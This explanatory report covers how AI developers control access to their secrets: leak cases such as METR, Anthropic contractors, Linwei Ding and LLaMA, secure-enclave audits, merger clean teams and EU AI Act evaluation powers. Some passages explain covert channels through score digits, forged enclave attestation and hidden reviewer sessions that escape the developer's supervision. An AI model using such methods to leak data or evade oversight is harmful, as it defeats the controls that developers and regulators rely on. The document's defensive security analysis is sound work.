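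The same report disclosed a much larger gap in Anthropic's control over contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people used its feedback platforms with the biological filters switched off. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording suspicious requests for review. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and staff who read the most worrying ones found no clearly concerning misuse.

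### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, was authorized to see confidential information about the computer systems Google uses to train AI. According to his original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), he copied more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023. He pasted their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google monitored certain outgoing transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

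On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files, or that he had founded a start-up in China. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as the start-up's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. It also found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge while Ding was in China.

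Google's logs therefore already contained the evidence when he signed the statement on 8 December. If Google had routinely searched a person's past transfers after a first suspicious upload, it would have found the evidence three weeks sooner, though still too late to stop the copying.

A second indictment in 2025 raised the number of files Linwei Ding was accused of stealing to more than 1,000, and prosecutors presented evidence at trial about more than 2,000 pages, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

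On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day, for the trade-secret thefts. He must also pay over $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500. Ding is appealing.

The indictment describes the trade secrets as restricted to employees whose jobs related to them. According to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some had no confidentiality notice. The jury still found that he had stolen trade secrets. But if the lawyers were right about how many employees had access, Google had not applied its need-to-know rule to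 much of what he took.

### Meta's LLaMA model

Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on a mixture of human and technical errors and weak protections. Meta had chosen who could receive the model, but had no technical means of stopping a recipient from passing it on. Once strangers had copied the files, nothing could limit the damage, because a developer can't recall files the way it can cancel an access key.

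### Fewer people or better systems

The table sorts the cases by main cause. The last two columns are judgements, since nobody can rerun the events.

| Case | Main cause | Would fewer people have helped? | What else could have prevented or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's key, March 2026 | Stolen credentials | No | A ban on METR keys on personal servers, and a spending limit |
| METR's database, May 2026 | Mistake | No | Separate systems for public websites, and checks for misfiled data |
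| Surge AI's folder, 2025 | Mistake | No | Sharing only with named accounts |
| Anthropic's data store, March 2026 | Mistake | No | Storage that is private by default |
| Mercor, 2026 | Probably stolen credentials | Very little | Checks on outside software, and less customer data at one supplier |
| Anthropic's contractors, April 2026 | Misuse by insiders | Partly | Keys that work only for assigned tasks |
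| Mythos and the online forum, April 2026 | Misuse by an insider | Partly | Credentials that open only assigned models |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Theft by an insider | Partly | Closer monitoring of copied text and uploads |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably a leak by an approved recipient | Partly | Access through an interface, with the weights on Meta's servers |

Giving fewer people access would not have reliably prevented any of these cases. METR lost its key through one researcher with one server. Ding would have been on even a short access list for his own project, although a stricter rule might have kept other material from him. His job included software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company, while two of the four thefts in the first indictment concerned designs for Google's own chips.

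*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the view of David Lindner, a security executive, that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports this view. If each of 2,000 people had only a one in 2,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. But the leak reportedly happened through a contractor that evaluated models and was apparently not one of those companies, so giving fewer companies access might not have prevented it.

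None of the cases clearly began with an account that someone forgot to close after a review, but access that stayed open did make some of them worse. METR's attacker could return for three weeks, and the forum group reportedly still had access to Mythos two weeks after Anthropic announced it. Cases involving forgotten accounts may also be under-represented because nobody is watching those accounts.

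Public cases probably also undercount leaks by people relative to leaks from systems, because a stranger can find an open folder, while an employee who tells a friend about a training method may leave no trace. This would make limiting information to small groups look less useful than it is.

### Why these cases give no leak rate

To calculate a leak rate, one would need to know how many leaks occurred and how much access people had. If $k$ leaks are public, $q$ is the share of all leaks that become public, and $E$ is the total access in person-months, the number of leaks per person-month is

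$$\frac{k}{qE}$$

Suppose $k$ is 9, the number of cases in the table. If half of all leaks become public and people had 100,000 person-months of access, the leak rate is 0.018% per person-month. If one in twenty becomes public and people had 10,000 person-months of access, the rate is 1.8%, a hundred times higher. Both pairs of figures are invented, and the public evidence doesn't favour either. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents and that there is no comprehensive framework for reporting them publicly.

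Even the figure of nine may be too high, because two of the cases may be the same event and METR doesn't believe anyone took data through the flaw in its website.

Anthropic's feedback platforms come closest to providing both numbers, with about 50,000 people, a few of whom are known to have misused a key. That is a rate far below 0.1%, but Anthropic learned of the misuse only because an outsider reported it, so there may have been other cases. Outsiders also found Surge's folder and the bug in METR's website. The number of known leaks therefore depends heavily on who happens to look and who publishes. METR disclosed two near misses in detail, which makes its record look worse than that of an organisation that kept quiet about the same problems.

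## Tests of technology that allows review without handing over the data

METR lost an API key through one researcher's server, and Meta lost control of LLaMA after sending out copies. A reviewer who never holds a developer's secrets can't lose them in these ways. Researchers and a few developers have therefore tested tools that let outsiders study a model without holding its weights. Some of these tools also hide the reviewer's questions from the developer.

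### Interfaces on the developer's servers

With a restricted query interface, the reviewer sends a prompt, the developer's software runs it, and the reviewer gets back only the kinds of output both sides agreed on. The developer can cap the number of prompts and hold back details such as the probability of each word, which could reveal the width of the model. This takes little extra work because developers already run similar interfaces for customers. However, the developer can read every prompt, and the reviewer has to trust the developer about which model answered.

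Remote measurement tools also run on the developer's servers, but they return selected measurements from inside the model. A reviewer might receive the numbers that one layer of the model produces while it reads a prompt, or push those numbers in a chosen direction and watch how the answer changes. The weights stay where they are, but the measurements can be enormous. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each of which produces 6,000 numbers of two bytes for every token:

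$$80\times6{,}000\times2\ \text{bytes}=960{,}000\ \text{bytes}$$

At nearly a megabyte per token, a test with a million tokens would produce almost a terabyte of data. A developer that normally limits outgoing data has good reason to release only a few layers, or summaries of them.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for such measurements that would run inside a secure enclave, with a checkpoint that limits what leaves. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the measurement layer as a design that someone still has to build and test.

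### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave, which Hurel and colleagues recommend as a defence against model theft, runs the developer's model and the reviewer's test on one machine while hiding each side's material from the other and from the machine's operator. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure for using one:

1. The developer and the reviewer agree to run a test, and one of them rents a machine with enclave chips. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
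2. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect, a process called attestation. If the software is public, either side can rebuild it and work out the correct hashes for itself.
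4. Each side submits its code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
5. The developer sends the weights and the reviewer sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the keys to its memory.

Approving the code is difficult because it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that even secret code consists of simple operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. A developer can black out part of its code if the enclave guarantees that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out. The reviewer then knows the hidden code can't copy the questions elsewhere, but doesn't learn how the model works. Each side can also give the other a mock version of its material to practise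 on.

Attestation proves which software ran, but not that the software was harmless. If both sides approve a program that writes the questions to a file the developer can open, the developer will get the questions.

### Early tests

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, added a way for the public to check the result. Let $S$ be the enclave's software, $M$ the model, $T$ the test and $R$ the result. With a hash function $H$ and the chip's secret key $k$, the enclave publishes a signature that in simplified form is

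$$\sigma=\operatorname{Sign}_k\bigl(H(S),\,H(M),\,H(T),\,R\bigr)$$

Anyone can confirm that this model got this result on this test without seeing the model or the test. If the developer later serves customers from an enclave too, that enclave can show the same $H(M)$. Customers would then know they were using the model the reviewer tested, which an ordinary review can't establish. But the developer would have to run its whole service in enclaves.

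The prototype ran a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, compressed to fit into an enclave on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but by its own prices that is the ratio for processors without an enclave. Adding the enclave multiplied that cost by about 2.2.

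The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. If auditors examined only a compressed version, the developer would have to persuade people that it was a fair substitute for the full model.

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried an enclave with a GPU in a pilot with staff from Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Loading the material, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

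The researcher in that pilot could see the model's entire design, but nothing secret was at risk. Charnock and colleagues cite the pilot as evidence that enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once, which is inconvenient for a government institute and a company several time zones apart.

### Google's test with real secrets

In August 2026, Google announced the first such test of a private model against private questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on one NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from the reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

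Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. Trask and colleagues were more cautious in their technical report, writing that AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its questions because rebuilding the model's software entirely from public components would have taken too much work. Google told AVERI about this limit, and AVERI accepted it. The process also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system.

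AVERI therefore still had to trust the company it was reviewing, though much less than if it had typed the questions into Google's ordinary interface. The paper's 30 authors come from the developer, the reviewers, the benchmark's owner and OpenMined, which made the software, and nobody without a stake in the project has published an assessment of it.

### Larger models and running costs

The largest test so far used GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the test with a measurement tool from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a paper for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves. The enclave made the model 6.7% slower in ordinary use and 33.4% slower with the measurement tool.

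The difference arises because encryption slows the link between a machine's main processor and its GPUs but barely slows the GPUs themselves. Normally the processor records the instructions for producing one token, and the GPU replays the recording. The tool has to copy out numbers at each layer, which a recording doesn't allow, so the processor sends hundreds of instructions one by one over the encrypted link.

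The 33.4% figure also leaves out the delay caused by the tool itself, because both runs it compares use the tool. In the same series of tests, another model took 0.445 seconds to do a job normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave. Inspecting that model privately therefore took almost five times as long as running it normally, and most of the delay came from the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better-designed tool to avoid some of it.

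| Test | Model | Hardware | Running cost | What each side could still learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, UK institute and OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2 | H100 in Microsoft's cloud | 71 seconds to load, run and return results; no price | The researcher saw the model's full design |
| Attestable audits, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Everyone could see the overall result |
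| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | Eight H200s | 33.4% slower than the same measurements without an enclave | A reviewer would get selected internal measurements |
| Google and AVERI, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size undisclosed | One H100 in Google's cloud | Not measured | AVERI read the model's answers; Google knew the broad topics |

Estimates for newer chips differ. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal performance on its Blackwell chips, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also finds almost no loss after changes to the software and settings. Phala, which sells enclave services, measured losses of 13% to 26% on one of the fastest Blackwell chips. It found that the relative penalty grows as GPUs get faster, because the encrypted link doesn't speed up as much.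 The delay from even a 26% loss is small compared with the staff time a review takes, so speed is unlikely to be the deciding factor for a fixed test.

Model size could be an obstacle to this kind of review. NVIDIA's enclaves can span up to eight GPUs, but Trask and colleagues expect the most advanced models, with trillions of weights, to need clusters of many machines. The paper on the 2024 pilot warns that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could reveal details of a model's design.

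### Weaknesses in the hardware and the results

In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access to a machine could extract the secret keys used by Intel's and AMD's enclaves, SecurityWeek reported. The attack can also undermine NVIDIA's protections. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass attestation, and the other side would then send its secrets to a machine whose operator can read them.

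The risk of a physical attack therefore depends partly on who owns the data centre. In Google's pilot, the weights never left Google's cloud, so an attack would mainly have threatened the reviewers' questions. Nothing suggests that Google attempted one, but the protection was weakest against Google, which had the most to gain from seeing the questions. Using another company's data centre, as the 2024 pilot did, reduces this problem but requires both sides to trust that company's staff.

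Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also gives an attacker more places to steal the confidential data from. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three enclaves independently had a 10% chance of being broken. The chance that all three were broken would be 0.1%, but the chance that at least one was broken and exposed the data would be 27%.

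The agreed results can leak information even when the hardware works perfectly. A developer could submit a model that answers only chemistry questions, and the score would show roughly how much of the test was about chemistry. A dishonest reviewer could write test code that hides information in the last digits of a score. Six digits can carry about 20 bits, because $\log_2(10^6)\approx19.9$, which is too little to steal the model's weights but enough to reveal its width. Rounding the scores and limiting the number of runs would reduce both risks.

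McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers can regard the size of their weights as highly sensitive, and even the choice of hardware can reveal information about it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted entirely into it at one byte per weight, the model had at most about 80 billion weights.

### Investigations and documents

Enclaves work best when both sides know in advance what they want to compute. An on-premises review is better suited to investigations like METR's at OpenAI, where the team found gaps in its evidence, asked for more and changed its methods as it went. If every new question needed 27 minutes of approval, as in the 2024 pilot, a reviewer could get about 22 questions approved in a ten-hour day. Practice would speed up some approvals, but a reviewer can't use an enclave to interview an engineer or find out that a puzzling word is an agent's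 name.

Documents might be easier to handle. *Auditor in a box* points out that people normally have to specify a private computation formally, and suggests instead putting a trusted language model inside the enclave, where it could read confidential files and answer a question about them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tests a version of this on an H100. One task uses 250 documents in 14 categories. A model from a different developer monitors and paraphrases the output to keep private details from leaking.

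Technology that allows review without handing over the data could reduce the number of people who read raw documents, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. METR's AI agents invented differences between transcripts and missed data, and the team could correct these errors because it had the originals. A reviewer who received only an answer from a sealed machine could not check it against the originals. A reasonable compromise would be to let one person from each side inspect a random sample of the documents.

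### Who still has access

An enclave prevents the reviewer's staff and subcontractors from copying the weights. It also prevents the developer's employees from reading the reviewer's prompts, which some could normally do through the logs, and keeps out the cloud company's administrators unless they attack the hardware.

The engineers who prepare the weights and the model's software still need access, although they usually had it already. Someone on the auditor's side also has to write the questions and judge the answers. AVERI's staff read Gemini's full answers, so they learned as much about its behaviour as they would have through an ordinary interface. Lawyers and executives will probably still see the results.

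The people who build the enclave's software don't need to see the secrets, but a flaw they introduce could expose all of them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists the environment where engineers develop and build enclave software as a component of a secure design. Faults in an enclave are also hard to diagnose because nobody can look inside while it runs. Engineers under time pressure may be tempted to repeat a failed test outside the enclave, using the real questions.

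Hiding the prompts also prevents the developer from supervising the reviewer. A reviewer with access to a model without its usual safeguards could use a private session to plan a cyberattack, and the developer wouldn't see the request or the answer. The two sides could agree to run an automatic filter inside the enclave that stops the session if it detects misuse. But the filter would have to distinguish misuse from legitimate tests of dangerous abilities, and the prompts for both can look identical.

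## Access to information during business negotiations

A prospective buyer could use a secure enclave to test a developer's model without receiving the weights. But before paying billions of dollars, the buyer also wants to know things that testing can't show, such as what customers pay, what the next model will cost to train and which researchers are likely to leave. An auditor may want some of the same records and may bargain hard over its terms, as METR did with Anthropic, but it has no competing product to improve. A buyer, investor or large customer often has one, and its staff will remember what they read even if the talks fail.

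Competition law also limits what the two sides can share, and they can't waive that limit. Companies that plan to merge remain independent until the deal closes. If they tell each other their future prices, they may stop competing before then, or compete less if the deal falls through. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these rules, and its staff published guidance on them in 2018. In one case they describe, the chief executives of two merging hair transplant companies repeatedly exchanged details of future products, price floors, discounts and expansion plans. The FTC did not challenge the merger, but it brought charges over the exchange.

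### Controls from the first meeting to the last

Both sides usually sign a confidentiality agreement before sharing any files. It limits use of the material to evaluating the deal, specifies who may see it and sets how long the duty of confidentiality lasts. Technology companies sometimes add a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember without notes. A developer should refuse this clause if its best training method is short enough to remember. Even without the clause, the developer has to discover and prove a breach to enforce the agreement, usually after the harm is done.

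The seller then puts documents in a data room, which is now usually a website that records who opens each file. FTC staff suggest matching the contents to the stage of the sale. Many bidders may look early on, when they need little detail, but as the field narrows, the remaining bidders need more detail and the seller needs stronger safeguards. An AI developer might show ten bidders its total revenue, three of them its contracts with the customers' names removed, and only the last one its training costs. It has little reason to show anyone the weights or training code before closing. FTC staff also recommend preventing bidders from downloading or emailing confidential files, though bidders could still photograph the screen.

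The bidder names a clean team to review the most sensitive files. The FTC's staff say that the team should exclude anyone responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning, and that outside lawyers should vet every member, including people who join later. They don't suggest a maximum size. If the bidder also builds AI models, it should keep its own model researchers off the team, but few other people can judge whether a training method is worth the price. The bidder can hire independent experts, but they may soon work for another developer. Some clean-team agreements bar members from competing work for a time after a failed deal, which is a demanding restriction for a leading researcher.

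Colleagues outside the clean team get summaries in place of raw figures, after a lawyer has checked them. The guidance recommends hiding customers' names and combining figures, but combined figures can still give secrets away. Suppose a seller reports revenue of $50 million from five customers in March and $62 million from the same five plus a new one in April. The new customer pays

$$62-50=12\ \text{million dollars}$$

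and the bidder may know its name from the news. Technical secrets can escape in the same way. If a training run cost $200 million and chips rent for $2 an hour, a bidder can estimate that the run took 100 million chip-hours. These figures are invented, but the FTC staff warn sellers about the general problem, including the risk from documents added to a data room later.

When the talks end, the bidder returns or destroys the material. The guidance advises sellers to give clear instructions, set penalties for breaking them and check that the bidder has complied. It also recommends requiring bidders to destroy their own analyses, since a spreadsheet built from the seller's prices can be as useful as the prices. People will still remember some of what they read, so the earlier decision about who could read the files matters more than these steps.

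FTC staff have seen companies write good procedures and then follow them carelessly. The staff advise lawyers who discover an improper exchange of information to stop it and tell the agency before the agency finds the documents in its own review.

### Insider lists

When a company's shares trade publicly, someone who knows about a deal can profit by trading before the news comes out. Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, therefore requires companies to keep an insider list, a record of everyone working for them who has access to inside information. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on the share price. The list covers advisers and accountants as well as employees. Anyone acting on the company's behalf,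 such as its law firm, must also keep a list.

Each entry includes the person's identity, the reason for including them and the date and time they gained access, according to a guide to the French rules by the law firm Willkie. Under the UK's version of the regulation, Willkie explains, companies must also keep the list for five years, send it to the regulator on request and take all reasonable steps to have each person acknowledge their legal duties in writing. German companies have to update their lists continuously, according to BaFin's *Information obligations for issuers*. The Norwegian regulator Finanstilsynet cites its ministry's view that the duty to keep a list begins when a company delays publishing inside information and so has to keep it confidential. In a merger, that can be long before the announcement.

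American law has no general rule requiring a company to keep such a list, but companies and their lawyers often keep one for each deal and forbid the people on it to trade. They may need it later, because FINRA, which oversees American brokers, often asks merging companies for the names of everyone who knew about a deal before the announcement. Regulation FD generally requires a company that gives price-sensitive information to analysts or investors to publish it too, unless the recipients have agreed to keep it confidential.

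Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Article 18 covers companies that have approved the trading of their securities in the EU, so it wouldn't apply to a developer whose shares trade only in the United States unless the developer also listed bonds on a European exchange.

Besides mergers, inside information at an AI developer could include results from an unreleased model, a serious security incident or a damaging external review, since any of these could move the share price. Anthropic's full risk report is to go to at least 200 employees. If it contained price-sensitive information, none of them could lawfully trade on it before it became public, and a company subject to Article 18 would have to list them all by name. The law allows a company to share it this widely, but these rules give its lawyers a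 reason to prefer a shorter distribution list. The six METR employees with desks at Anthropic may also learn inside information.

An insider list would show how many people have access, but it goes to the regulator rather than the public, and there is no limit on how many people it can include. It also leaves out secrets that don't affect the share price, which could include a training method worth a great deal to a competitor.

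### Dividing a deal team of 40

Suppose a developer is negotiating to license its technology to a larger company. The developer has 40 people working on the deal and groups them by what they need to know. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | People | What they can open | What they can't open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical detail | 10 engineers, security staff and patent lawyers | Model design, training methods and the timetable | Price limits and customer contracts |
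| Prices | 6 negotiators, finance staff and commercial lawyers | The lowest acceptable price, customer prices and the timetable | Model design and training methods |
| Timetable only | 24 people in IT, personnel, communications and administration | Dates and their own tasks | Technical detail and prices |

If all 40 people could open everything, there would be 120 combinations of a person and a kind of information. Dividing access reduces this to $10+6+40=56$, because only 10 people can open the technical detail and 6 the prices, while all 40 can open the timetable. If we assume the same invented 0.5% chance of a leak per person as before, the chance of a leak falls from about 18% to 5% for the technical detail and to 3% for prices. It stays at 18% for the timetable.

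The true numbers are probably a little higher, because one of the 24 people runs the data room and may be able to open every file. That would bring the totals to 11 people with access to technical detail and 7 with access to prices. The developer can reduce this exposure by encrypting the most sensitive files so that the administrator can manage but not read them.

The division also makes it harder to set a price. The negotiators need to know what a training method is worth, but not how it works. An engineer can tell them that it would save a competitor about six months. But engineers who expect the method to be obsolete by spring might not realise that this affects the price. It would be sensible to let one senior lawyer see both sets of files and look for such gaps, since this adds only one person to a group.

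If the developer had to keep a European insider list, dividing the team might not shorten it. The fact that a large deal will be signed on a certain date can be price-sensitive by itself, so all 40 people might belong on the list. A codename for the other company would help only if the 24 couldn't guess what the project was.

### Scale AI and its customers

Controls on a deal team do not protect secrets that a developer has already given to a supplier. Scale AI prepares training data for AI developers, who often share proprietary data and prototype products with it. In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

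Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) cites five sources who said Meta's competitors feared Meta could learn their research priorities and plans. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, but now planned to leave. Microsoft was also pulling back, and Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave.

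The investment wasn't the only reason, as Google had been looking for additional suppliers for more than a year. OpenAI said it had already been reducing its work with Scale because it needed more specialised data (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). But only days earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had indicated that the company would keep working with Scale.

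Scale promised that Meta would get no access to its internal systems or customers' confidential information. Wang would stay on the board but step aside where he had a conflict of interest, according to Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*. Bizz Buzz's *Scale AI Stands Firm* reports that Scale's interim chief executive said the board couldn't see data about individual customers. A Scale spokesperson said in CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) that Meta's stake carried no voting power.

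These are reasonable protections for files, but they are Scale's own assurances, and they can't remove knowledge that people already have. Wang took about ten employees with him to Meta, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). In July 2026, Scale AI (2026) named him as chairman of its board, a more prominent role than the ordinary directorship it had described a year earlier.

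None of these reports shows that Meta obtained a customer's secrets. The customers acted because it was possible, which makes sense when they would be unlikely to notice a leak and could switch suppliers quickly. By November 2025, Scale's website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers, although its finance chief told CNBC that the data business had grown every month since the deal. Scale's total revenue rose from $870 million in 2024 to nearly $1 billion in 2025, while the company shifted investment towards AI applications for businesses and governments. In 2026 it cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI developers, according to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*.

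Developers can reserve the right to withdraw their data from a supplier if a competitor invests in it. An ordinary change-of-control clause might not cover such an investment. Meta, for example, bought less than half of Scale and got no voting rights.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and Microsoft

When OpenAI tried to buy the AI coding company Windsurf for $3 billion in 2025, the concern was that Microsoft could gain access to a competitor's technology. Microsoft owns GitHub, whose Copilot tool competes with Windsurf. According to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025), a 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, including any that OpenAI acquired. Microsoft and OpenAI would have to negotiate any exception.

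Accounts differ on whether Microsoft or Windsurf was the obstacle to the deal. Axios described Microsoft's access to Windsurf's technology as a sticking point in Microsoft's talks with OpenAI. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* reports that Microsoft was willing to give up the technology and, citing Business Insider, that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, didn't want Microsoft to have it. Bloomberg also reported that the deal collapsed because Windsurf wanted to keep Microsoft out, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Swoops in to Make a $2.4 Billion Deal With a Startup*. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* makes the weaker claim that Microsoft's access was part of the reason. If Microsoft was willing to give up the technology, it is hard to see why the question of its access alone would have ended the deal.

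None of these accounts reports that Microsoft saw Windsurf's technology. OpenAI never completed the purchase, so it never owned the technology that Microsoft might have claimed.

OpenAI confirmed that its period of exclusive talks with Windsurf had expired (Garfinkle, 2025, *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*). Google then hired Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, and several colleagues, and paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology (Cai, Hu and Lamba, *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*). Mohan therefore joined one of OpenAI's main competitors knowing what OpenAI had offered for Windsurf, and probably something about its plans for coding tools. Nobody has reported that he passed anything on. A clean team couldn't have prevented this exposure, because a buyer can hardly hide its offer from the chief executive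 of the company it wants to buy.

A right to see technology can also be less useful than it sounds. A source quoted by Windows Central said that OpenAI didn't have to share unfinished products and could hand over finished ones as late as possible. Microsoft's employees reportedly needed repeated help to understand what they received and didn't know what to ask.

Sellers should still ask early which other companies have rights to a buyer's technology. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, under terms it announced in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last through 2030 or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that its licence to the models and products would no longer be exclusive but would still run through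 2032. A company selling itself to OpenAI would need to find out whether those rights cover what it is selling, preferably before it opens the data room.

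## Access by regulators and courts

A developer can walk away from a buyer or voluntary reviewer that it thinks wants to see too much, but not from a regulator or court with the legal power to demand information. It can still argue about what to hand over, who may see it and where, though somebody else decides if the two sides can't agree.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and information from developers. If the answers don't establish whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, according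 to its official page *Article 92*. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for access to a model's weights and the machines that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This is at least as deep as AL3, and it includes write access and access to computing infrastructure, two of the kinds of access rated most dangerous in the RUSI matrix.

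The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't routinely ask for everything. But the developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also specify how fast the model must respond, so a developer can't comply by offering an interface too slow to use.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This protects the test questions, but a developer without logs could easily miss an intruder using an evaluator's stolen password. The Commission could keep and check its own logs instead, although the regulation doesn't explicitly require this.

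The developer has little say over who does the evaluation. The Commission can advertise for experts, choose them from a standing list or appoint members of its scientific panel on AI. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR, for example, would have several agreements to declare. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably necessary because many of the people who can test advanced models have worked with the companies that build them.

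A developer can object that an expert lacks the required independence or skill, but it has no veto. The regulation sets no maximum number of experts.

### Secrets in the Commission's files

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and the people working for it to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The regulation extends these duties to outside experts. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and it can dismiss an expert who fails to keep the material safe.

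If the Commission formally accuses a developer of breaking the rules, the developer has a right to see the evidence, some of which may have come from its competitors. The regulation limits access to this evidence much as a clean team does in a merger. The developer receives redacted copies of the documents cited in the accusation. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the developer names in advance, can read the unredacted file, and they may not discuss it with the developer's staff. The Commission can require them to read some or all of it at its own offices.

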